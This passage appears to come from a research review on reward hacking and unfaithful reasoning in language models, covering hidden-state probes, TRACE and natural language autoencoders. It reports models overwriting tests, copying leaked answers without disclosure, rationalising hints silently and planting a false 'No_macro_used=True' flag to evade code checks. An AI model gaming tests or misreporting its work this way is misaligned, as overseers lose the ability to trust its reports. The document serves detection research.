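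On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers tested only with editable tests, the file features scored 0.995, clearly better than the best single probe on hidden states, which scored 0.939. Just checking whether the model had changed the test file scored 0.942.

When asked, Qwen3-8B recognised hard-coded outputs on read-only tests about as well as the probes did. It was much worse at recognising edited tests, which might mean that its hidden states contained information it couldn't put into an answer. But the comparison again favours the probes, because they had learned from labelled examples and the model had its thinking mode turned off.

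Unlike the file features, a probe on hidden states can run before the code is finished. The best probe scored 0.833 a quarter of the way through the final round and 0.917 halfway through, when a self-report probe scored 0.899. This could help stop a hack early, but the experiment didn't measure whether the warning came before the shortcut began. The probe also had information from earlier rounds, and the researchers didn't test a text classifier on the unfinished code.

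A much smaller experiment shows how a nearly perfect probe can be useless. A researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B to do arithmetic, with a deliberate bug in the grader. The grader also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus, so for 30 − 12 + 5 it would accept both 23 and 47. The model never found this loophole by itself, so the researcher put the wrong value in the prompt as the answer from "a previous attempt", added an example of copying it and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the number every time.

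A linear probe detected the hack with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt caught every hack, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, so it gave almost no early warning.

The researcher then changed the grader to require several lines of working, hoping to produce a better-disguised hack. The model did the actual arithmetic instead, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Reinforcement learning can reward a hack only if the model sometimes produces it, and this model apparently never wrote fake working that ended in the hinted number. These were single runs of a very small model on a toy task, so they don't show that disguised hacks are rare in general.

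### Shortcut-taking and deception

A model might represent reward hacking as a shortcut, as deception, or as neither. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tried to distinguish these possibilities without using hacked code to build their probes. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences each for shortcuts, deception and evaluation awareness. The sentences in a pair were as similar as possible apart from the concept. For example, one shortcut sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing the problems, because the metric rewards closures, and its partner describes fixing the problems properly. One deception sentence describes hiding one's intentions while pretending to cooperate, and the evaluation-awareness sentences are about being tested.

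The direction for each concept is an average difference between hidden states:

d = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the hidden state at the last token of a sentence that expresses the concept, h⁻ is the corresponding state for its partner, and N is the number of pairs. The researchers used 60 pairs to find each direction and the other 20 to test it. All three directions ordered all 20 test pairs correctly. The researchers scored a piece of code with hidden state h by calculating h·d.

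Phi-4-mini-instruct, with about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were then trained on programming problems using GRPO. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although nobody had told them to. At first, they often wrote replacement tests that their own code failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success, and eventually learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed. After training, Phi hacked 99.9% of the test problems and Llama 78.9%.

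The shortcut score rose with the hacking rate in both models, and stayed flat when they trained without access to the tests. It separated hacked attempts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.970. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored only 0.51 to 0.57. The deception score rose modestly in both models, but its values for hacked and honest attempts overlapped considerably. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi and hardly changed in Llama. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represented hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking, and less as deliberate deceit or awareness of the evaluator.

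This is evidence against treating every hack probe as a lie detector. The sentences contained no code, so the shortcut direction couldn't encode what a rewritten test looks like. If learning to hack had mainly meant learning to deceive, the deception score should have risen much more. Training doesn't seem to have distorted the deception direction, because when the researchers derived all three directions again from the trained models, each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original.

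The result is less informative about hacks that a model conceals. These models rewrote the tests openly in the code they submitted, and nobody asked them to describe what they had done, so there was no false report for a deception direction to detect. The researchers also had no examples of code known to be deceptive, and it's unclear whether a direction taken from sentences about hidden motives would detect deception in code.

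The choice of sentences may also have favoured the shortcut direction. Its examples describe gaming a metric, which is very close to the definition of reward hacking, while most of the published deception examples describe secret intentions. The style directions are useful controls for superficial differences, but they don't address this problem. It is also unclear which tokens the scores came from. The paper's description of how the scores are used in training refers to the last token of the prompt, where every attempt at the same problem would have the same hidden state.

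Wu and Tang chose two models from before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a standard part of training, so that any hacking would come from their own experiment. Neither is a reasoning model, though. The results suggest that a small model can learn to rewrite tests without a strong representation of deceit. They don't show what happens when a reasoning model hides a hack and then reports that it solved the problem.

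### Hacking and declining in a reasoning model

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found a closer connection with dishonesty. They studied the reasoning model Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with corrupted tests that an honest solution couldn't pass. Their data was 103 long transcripts, including 42 successful hacks. A language model labelled passages of about a sentence as hacking or declining to hack. The researchers then found a direction pointing from declining towards hacking.

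The directions for hacking and declining passages had a cosine similarity of 0.35, probably because both kinds of passage tend to occur when the model is about to finish its reasoning and act. A probe trained to separate hacking passages from all other text might therefore partly detect that a decision is near. Comparing hacking with declining avoids this problem, which could affect other labels.

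When the researchers translated the direction into words, the hacking end included "trick" and "disguise", while the other end included the Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct". They also added the direction to the model's hidden states while it wrote short stories in which a character faced an awkward question. Pushing towards hacking made the characters lie more often, and pushing away made them lie less often, though the effect was smaller.

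This complicates the opportunism reading but doesn't refute it. Declining to hack often means openly submitting a solution that fails, so a contrast between hacking and declining could easily also reflect a difference in honesty. Making a fictional character lie also isn't the same as making a model lie about its own work. The labels came from passages in which the model discussed or carried out a hack, so the direction may not detect a hack that the model's reasoning never mentions.

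Meek and colleagues showed that directions of this kind can affect behaviour. They capped how far the hidden state could move towards hacking while the model reasoned. This reduced the hacking rate from 27% to 3% or less, with no significant loss of ability on the original tasks. The model therefore seems to use information contained in these directions.

### The model's own assessment as the label

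The labels described so far don't record whether the model considers its solution a hack. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used labels that come closer in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems with incomplete tests that it could exploit. At intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit the tests. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5 for evidence of each kind of assessment. The researchers then used the hidden states from just before the answers to find a direction for each kind.

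The solutions stayed the same throughout training, so a change in the scores couldn't come from the model writing different hacks. However, the labels describe the answer the model is about to give, so a direction might predict that answer without showing that the model held the same view while writing a solution.

An example from the paper shows why a label for the model's assessment is still useful. At several points in training, the model tried to pass the tests for a sorting problem by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. At step 40, the model treated this as a legitimate solution in its reasoning. At step 80 it expressed doubt, and by step 140 it acknowledged that the object didn't sort anything but submitted it because the tests would accept it. A label for attempted or successful hacks would be the same in all three cases. Only the step 140 response is a clear case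 of the model recognising that it is gaming the tests, and the model states this in its chain of thought.

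## Hacks and hints that the chain of thought leaves out

Late in Beigi and colleagues' training run, the model wrote in its chain of thought that its code didn't sort anything. Other models exploit a loophole or follow a hint while writing what looks like ordinary work on the problem, so a monitor that only reads the reasoning may miss what produced the answer. To find the cause, researchers change the prompt or cut the reasoning short and check the effect on the answer, or they examine the hidden states.

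### Forcing an answer before the reasoning is finished

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that models hack when exploiting a loophole is easier than solving the task. A model that relies on a loophole should then need only a small part of its written reasoning to earn the reward. Their method, TRACE (truncated reasoning AUC evaluation), tests this in five steps:

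1. The model writes a full chain of thought and an answer.
2. The researchers cut the chain at several points along its length.
3. At each cut, they insert the tags that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so the model has to answer at once.
4. They score the forced answers with the same flawed grader that the model trained on. For mathematics they average five answers per cut, and for code they use the share of tests that one answer passes.
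5. They plot the reward against the share of the chain the model had written. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.

Suppose one model copies a leaked answer and another works the problem out, with these made-up rewards:

| Share of the chain kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward when copying | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward when working it out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

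The area under straight lines joining the points is about 0.98 for the copying model and 0.28 for the other. This area is unrelated to AUROC. Both models earn the full reward in the end, and their chains could be equally long.

### Planted loopholes and labels that ignore the text

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. They planted loopholes either in the prompt or in the grader:

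| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The right answer stands before the question, like a problem number | Any negative number counts as right |
| Programming | The prompt contains a correct solution | Any code containing the word "else" passes |

The researchers labelled hacks by altering or removing the loophole, without relying on the chain of thought. For a loophole in the prompt, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and counted the model's original answer as a hack if the model then failed. For a loophole in the grader, they removed the flaw and graded the same answer again. These labels are stronger than a judge's opinion of the text because they show that the reward depended on the loophole.

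TRACE flags an answer if its score is above the model's average before training. The researchers compared it with a monitor, a larger Qwen model that read each answer with general instructions on how to recognise hacking. One test used a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to exploit hints. TRACE's F1 score approached 1 for mathematics, while the monitor's levelled off near 0.7. For code, TRACE reached about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 when only a quarter of the mathematics training problems contained a hint.

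Some of the honest examples in these tests came from prompts without a hint, so the task was partly to tell hinted prompts from unhinted ones. A simple check for the answer at the start of the prompt could also do that, but only someone who already knew about the loophole could write it. TRACE's main appeal is that it doesn't require this knowledge.

The researchers also tried to use TRACE to discover a loophole. They sorted answers into two clusters by score and asked a language model to compare the clusters, and the model identified the planted hints. This is weak evidence that TRACE can discover loopholes, because they had already told the model in its prompt that hacked cases typically have hints at the start of the question.

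### What the monitor missed, and what TRACE measures

Some chains contained visible signs of the hack. In one problem about arranging books on a shelf, the model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, and 48 was the leaked answer. In another case, the model concluded in its chain that n was 22 but submitted −22, which the faulty grader accepted. A careful reader could find both discrepancies without access to the model, but might not learn the reason for them. The monitor therefore scored low partly because it read the chains poorly, and a concealment gap can likewise result from a weak text classifier.

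A hack is also easier to spot in the chain of thought when it requires some calculation. Wang and colleagues replaced a hint such as 12 with a small calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. The model took longer to learn the shortcut, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor detected the hack more often because the model had to write out the calculation.

TRACE measures how much of the written reasoning a model needs to earn its reward. A model that needs little of it gets a high score, which can mean that it copied an answer, found the problem easy, or could easily guess the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that overthinks easy problems would get inflated scores, and that the method is poorly suited to multiple-choice questions. They suggest measuring the inflation on problems known to have no loopholes.

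Even a correct flag doesn't show that the model recognised a loophole. A model trained with the faulty mathematics grader might have learned only that negative answers earn rewards. Its forced answers would be negative from the start, so it would get a high TRACE score whether or not it represented the grader as faulty or its answer as wrong.

The programming prompts come closer to a test of honesty because they instructed the model not to use the supplied solution, and to say that it was cheating if it did. In one published example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model copied the solution and described the approach as if it had worked it out itself. The model failed when the supplied solution was wrong, so it had depended on copying, and it broke an explicit instruction by not saying so. But a small model might have stopped following that instruction during training, which rewarded only code that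 passed.

### Rationalising a hint

A hint can also change a model's answer without any training on loopholes. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The models were Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag marking the correct choice, or an answer inserted into the conversation as if the model had already given it. For a hint pointing to B, they labelled the responses like this:

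| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| A | A | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

In one case, Qwen3-8B chose A on a science question, then switched to B when a tag marked B as correct. Its chain of thought argued for B and didn't mention the tag. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model used as the monitor, read the full response and judged that the tag had not decided the answer. A probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states scored the response 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

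The researchers trained non-linear probes on hidden states from just before the chain of thought and from its end. Non-linear probes beat linear ones in most comparisons. For the expert and tag hints, but not the inserted answers, the researchers excluded chains containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising an admission in those words.

At the end of the chain of thought, the probes separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano did, although the advantage was smaller for Llama. Before the chain began, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano after reading all of it. When the early probes also had to distinguish motivated responses from resistant ones, their AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. So before a model has written any argument for the hinted answer, there is often some sign that it will follow the hint.

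The probes had an advantage over the GPT-5-nano monitor because they learned from labelled examples, while the monitor had only instructions. They may also be detecting whether the hinted option is right rather than whether the response is motivated. When the model can answer a question correctly without a hint, a motivated response can only follow a wrong hint, and an aligned response can only follow a right one. A probe that detected only whether the hinted option was right could therefore tell many motivated responses from aligned ones. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process right and wrong hints differently, and leave the question to later work.

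This explanation works less well for the early probes' harder task, because resistant responses also tend to follow wrong hints. On that task, the probe might be detecting the model's uncertainty. A model that is uncertain of the answer has more reason to rely on an expert, and its hidden states could encode that uncertainty without any plan to rationalise.

The researchers also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions where the hint was an expert's opinion, accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the chain, fell to near chance (0.25) in the middle and rose to 0.95 by the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, probes could recover the hint even from responses that hadn't followed it, so recovering it doesn't alone show that the hint determined the answer. The stronger evidence is that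 the answer changed when the researchers added the hint.

Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't test whether the features their probes detect cause the motivated reasoning. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing hidden states along linear directions restored the monitorability of the reasoning at rates of up to 46%. This suggests that directions in the hidden states can affect how much a chain of thought reveals, but it doesn't validate Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes.

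### Answers that a probe can read before the text gives them

Even without a hint or loophole, hidden states can contain an answer that the text has not yet given. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict each model's final answer from partial chains of thought in three ways: training a probe on the hidden states, forcing the model to answer early, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text and report whether the model had settled on an option.

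A linear probe on a single token performed close to chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines their hidden states, worked. Information about the answer therefore seems to be spread unevenly over the chain.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well almost from the start, and the text revealed it much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and that of the text monitor rose over the chain:

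| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near zero means that the two rose at about the same rate. The researchers call a high value a sign of performative reasoning, in which a model writes as if it were still working out an answer it already has. The value isn't the share of the text that is performative. On MMLU-Redux it is high largely because the probe was already accurate at the start and had little room to improve. GPT-OSS also had a noticeable gap on the harder questions, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the results.

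In one example, R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times before choosing B. If its answer was already fixed, most of this text did not affect it.

But a model can still change its answer after a probe predicts it with high confidence. On a question about Python, the probe was about 90% confident in an answer that was right for Python 2. R1 then corrected the version to Python 3 and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. Even when the answer stays the same, reasoning that looks redundant may be a check that could have changed it. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original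 accuracy, so the remaining reasoning was usually but not always unnecessary.

Boppana and colleagues also looked for moments when the text backtracked, reconsidered an option or reported a sudden realisation. These were about half as common per step in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout (0.020 against 0.045). Expressions of doubt therefore seem somewhat related to real uncertainty, but the researchers found no consistent relation between when these moments occurred and when the probe's prediction changed.

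### A belief not yet written down and a fact withheld

R1's early answer and Qwen3-8B's unmentioned tag are both present in hidden states while absent from the text. Unlike the tag, R1's answer isn't hidden from the reader, because R1 eventually writes that the answer is B, though later than a probe could have predicted it. The delay may matter for a monitor that needs an early warning.

Qwen3-8B's chain of thought never mentions the tag. The reader sees an argument for B and cannot tell from it that the model would have chosen A without the tag. The omission also affects how much the answer is worth, because a reader who trusts the argument is really trusting the tag. The same applies to a hack if the model reports that its code solves the problem without mentioning that it only passes the tests. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) found that information about hacks can persist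 in hidden states after it stops appearing in the written reasoning.

Boppana and colleagues explain late disclosure with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which a cooperative speaker is truthful, relevant, clear and brief. Training that rewards right answers tends to favour reasoning that is relevant and mostly true, but gives the model little reason to be brief or to state its conclusion early. They acknowledge that this account explains less about rationalised hints.

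Saying that a model withheld a fact implies that it knew the fact and left it out. The hint experiments show that a hint changed the answer and that the chain of thought didn't mention the hint, but the model may have had no usable representation of the hint's influence. Similarly, the order of options on a form can sway a person who then sincerely gives another reason for their choice.

### Turning hidden states into text

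A probe answers only the question its labels pose, so it can't reveal a motive that nobody thought to look for. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed an alternative that produces a written description of a hidden state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original hidden state. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

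L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the hidden state, V(h) is the verbaliser's description and R(V(h)) is the reconstructed hidden state. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, where descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors earn higher rewards. A description that leaves out important information should make reconstruction harder.

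This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text that produced each hidden state. Without this step, some early versions produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The trained systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states, so the descriptions left out a substantial part.

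The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. These findings cover only claims about the input text, which the researchers could check. It is harder to know how often descriptions of the model's reasoning are false.

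Researchers can check such descriptions by changing what the model should believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. When they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests, although some differences were within the noise. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated such awareness on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. These results support reading the descriptions for broad themes, but they don't show that any one description is accurate.

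### A false compliance flag

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its frontier models, in the model's system card. The task prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined a variable that the script never used:

```text
No_macro_used=True
```

The model's written output contained no reasoning about how its work would be graded, but the verbaliser's descriptions of the hidden states at the variable did. In one, the variable was a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and in another, a possible reason for it was "to cheat detection". Descriptions elsewhere in the session covered what a grader was likely to check.

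This case comes much closer to showing a knowing misreport than a probe detecting a shortcut does. The flag is a false statement about the model's own work, and it has no function in the script except, perhaps, to influence a reader or a checking program. Anyone who reads the script can see the macros and the flag without access to hidden states, and the descriptions add evidence of a motive.

That motive is also the hardest part to check. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might have inferred a plausible motive from the false flag beside a forbidden macro, even if the hidden state didn't contain that motive. The grader theme recurs at several tokens, which makes this less likely. Anthropic didn't test whether the unstated reasoning affected what the model wrote, so the case doesn't establish that the model added the flag because it expected a grader.

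Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run a causal test on Claude Opus 4.6 in a simpler setting. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the hidden state at the end of the formula. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's hidden state at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

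The model therefore used information about the reward that it didn't mention. The experiment doesn't show that the model intended to mislead, because anyone can see that 42 isn't odd, and the researchers note that the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle. The experiment also used a different model and task from the macro case, so it supports the method more than it supports the description of that case.

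Another case shows why references to deception in these descriptions need careful interpretation. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it was instructed to report results accurately. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's internal features suggested that it had calculated 491 before using the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's.

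The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every hidden state it describes. But the need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks the worry that written reasoning will reveal less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor hidden states directly.

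## How reinforcement learning can reward a false verdict

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to say something false if the grader rewards the statement without checking whether it is true. Bottman and Oblomkov worked out when this should happen and trained small models under conditions where it should and should not. They then used a probe, fitted before training, to test whether the models that had learned to give the false verdict still represented the truth.

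### A verdict that tests cannot confirm

Suppose a model has to judge this function, which should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression that starts at a and rises by d:

```python
def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    tn = a + (n - 2) * d
    return tn
```

The function is wrong because it should multiply d by n − 1. The model can answer CORRECT, or it can answer BUGGY and give an input that exposes the mistake. For `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)`, a correct version returns 9 and this one returns 7, so a program can confirm the counterexample. Tests can show that a program is wrong but can't prove that it is right, so a grader that relies on them rewards the answer CORRECT for every buggy program that passes its tests.

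Bottman and Oblomkov call a CORRECT answer on a buggy program a bluff, and a BUGGY answer with a counterexample an attempt. They give a reward of b for answering CORRECT on any program, r for a valid counterexample, and nothing for an invalid one. A bluff therefore always earns b, while an attempt on a buggy program earns r with probability p, the rate at which the model's counterexamples are valid.

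Most of their experiments use logic puzzles instead of code. Each puzzle gives some facts, some rules (for example, that p1 and p2 together imply p3) and a goal, and the model has to say whether the goal follows. It supports DERIVABLE with a proof, and UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. A program can check both the proof and the list, but the researchers still gave DERIVABLE a reward of b = 0.6 without a valid proof, compared with 1 with a valid proof, to make it the counterpart of CORRECT. They made each underivable puzzle by changing one item in one rule of a derivable puzzle, so the two kinds have the same length and number of rules.

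When the researchers rewarded only valid proofs and lists, at least 90% of the models' verdicts on underivable puzzles were true throughout training. So on this task, the models learned to bluff only when unproved claims were rewarded. This remedy isn't available for code, because the model has no way to prove that a program is correct.

### What one group of answers reinforces

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Take a group of n answers to one buggy program, of which k are bluffs and the rest are attempts. An attempt earns pr on average, so the expected average reward is:

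average = [k·b + (n − k)·pr] / n

Subtracting this from what each kind of answer earns gives its expected advantage, which GRPO uses to decide how strongly to reinforce or discourage it:

bluff: b − average = (n − k)/n · (b − pr)

attempt: pr − average = k/n · (pr − b)

Suppose a group has eight answers, three bluffs and five attempts. The reward is b = 1 for a bluff, r = 1.2 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, and attempts succeed with probability p = 0.66. An attempt then earns 0.792 on average, 0.208 less than a bluff. The advantage is 5/8 × 0.208 = +0.13 for a bluff and 3/8 × (−0.208) = −0.08 for an attempt. Training therefore makes bluffs more common, even though most attempts succeed and a successful attempt earns more than a bluff.

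These are averages over many groups. If three of the five attempts in one group succeed, the average reward is 0.825, and the advantages are +0.375 for each success, +0.175 for each bluff and −0.825 for each failure. Each success is reinforced more than each bluff, but the two failures outweigh the three successes, so the update discourages attempts overall. The model can still get better at finding counterexamples, because GRPO favours attempts that work over attempts that fail.

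The size of the advantage depends on how many answers are bluffs, but its sign depends only on whether pr is larger than b. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predict that true verdicts will survive training if pr/b is above 1. With p = 0.66 and b = 1, r would have to exceed about 1.52.

The calculation uses how often the model can prove its verdict, not how often it can recognise a buggy program. Suppose a model recognised every buggy program but found a working counterexample for only 66% of them. At r = 1.2, training would still push it towards CORRECT. A reward like this can therefore make what a model reports differ from what it represents, although the calculation does not show what happens to the representation.

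The threshold of 1 also depends on these researchers' choice to leave out a step of standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They calculate that including this step would lower the threshold to about 0.77 for one of their models, but they didn't train a model that way.

### Training on both sides of the threshold

The researchers measured p before reinforcement learning and then varied r. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the true verdict on at most 20% of the cases where the bluff was false, and as surviving if it did so on at least 60%. The table gives the nearest ratios at which every run collapsed and at which every run survived.

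| Task | Model | p | All collapsed at pr/b | All survived at pr/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, proofs two levels deep | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after extra training | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, proofs three levels deep | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after extra training | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
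| Code | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics, "I don't know" allowed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed. The third row includes a run with a ratio of 0.80, close to the worked example's 0.79. That run's share of true verdicts fell from 94% to 29% within 20 training steps and reached zero by step 60. The evidence is limited because most entries in the table rest on one or two runs, and the researchers ran each code setting only once. The code results also include no ratios between 0.95 and 2.00.

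In the mathematics task, the unchecked verdict is "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ. Adding λ to every payoff doesn't change any advantage and gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ, so the threshold is λ = p/(1 − p), or about 2.34. At four times that penalty, both runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Taken literally, many of those answers are false reports about what the model can do. But they could equally be a learned habit of declining, and the researchers didn't probe these models.

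### Why true verdicts can become rarer first

Comparing pr with b predicts where a run ends better than how it begins. The training data also includes correct programs, and CORRECT is the right answer for those. Reinforcing it there makes the model more likely to say CORRECT about buggy programs as well. Bottman and Oblomkov add a correction, κ, to allow for this. By their approximation, a training step raises the share of true verdicts on buggy programs when:

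p̃·r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s · (W₁·c)/(W₀·b)

W₀ measures how much the model's verdict varies between attempts at the same buggy program, and W₁ measures the same for correct programs. If h is the probability that the model answers BUGGY, each program contributes h(1 − h), which is 0.25 for an even split and close to 0 when the model nearly always gives the same verdict. The success rate p̃ gives more weight to buggy programs on which the verdict varies more. On correct programs, c is how much more reward the right verdict gets than the wrong one. The quantity s measures how strongly an update on correct programs changes the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy programs.

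For Qwen2.5-Coder, W₁/W₀ was 1.04 before training, s was 0.89, and c equals b on this task, so κ was about 0.92. The ratio pr/b, where p is the ordinary success rate, would have to be about 2.1 for true verdicts to become more common from the start. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy fell from 66% to zero by step 30, then recovered to 39% by step 100. The recovery fits the formula, because W₁ and therefore κ shrink as the model settles on the correct programs.

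Training on buggy programs alone removes κ. In the only run that did this, also at 1.25, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy at step 10, compared with 26% when the training data included correct programs. But by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

Rewarding counterexamples too heavily has a similar side effect. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%. Calling a correct program buggy earned no reward, so these false verdicts generalised from training on the buggy programs. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model a false verdict even when that verdict is never rewarded.

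### A race between bluffing and improving

Some runs that started just below the threshold recovered. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to two competing effects. As training continues, bluffs crowd out attempts, but the remaining attempts succeed more often. If the success rate passes b/r while the model still makes enough attempts, training starts to favor attempts over bluffs.

One experiment tested this explanation by comparing the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave an UNDERIVABLE verdict a reward of r with probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the supporting list was valid. Both gave the same expected reward at the start, but the lottery gave no extra reward for better attempts.

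| Task and starting pr/b | True verdicts at the end, checker | True verdicts at the end, lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level proofs, 0.93 | 76% and 35% (two runs) | 0% (one run) |
| Two-level proofs, 0.95 | 68% to 85% (four runs) | 0% to 1% (four runs) |
| Two-level proofs, 1.07 | 94% and 96% (two runs) | 87% (one run) |
| Three-level proofs, 0.92 | 20% to 47% (three runs) | 0% to 0.2% (three runs) |

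When the ratio started at 0.95, the checker raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio to 1.06 or 1.07. The model might have achieved this by attempting only easy puzzles, so the researchers compared its attempts with the original model's success on the same puzzles. Near the end of training, its attempts succeeded 12 percentage points more often than the original model's, with about 11 of those points coming from better attempts and one from easier puzzles.

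The researchers also built a simulation of the race and recorded its forecast for the three-level puzzles before those runs had finished. The simulation predicted that each checker run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the checker runs survived by the 60% standard, and all three lottery runs collapsed. However, the checker runs fell further by step 40 than the simulation had predicted.

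What a model learns from a given reward also depends on its earlier training. The three-level model first trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. It then trained with the rewards that had reduced the original model's true verdicts to between 4% and 15%. In three runs, the better-prepared model's true verdicts never fell below 67%. So even a reward that can be earned with unchecked claims need not teach a model to make false ones, if the model is good enough at earning the checked reward.

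### What the old probe detects after the collapse

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the original model's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. It classified puzzles as derivable or underivable with 99% accuracy on the two-level task. They applied this frozen probe, unchanged, to each trained model. They also fitted a new probe to each trained model, the refit probe. These five runs show the range of results:

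| Run | True verdicts on underivable puzzles | Refit probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, pr/b = 0.40 | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| Lottery, pr/b = 0.95 | 1% | 97.9% | 72.5% | 0.987 |
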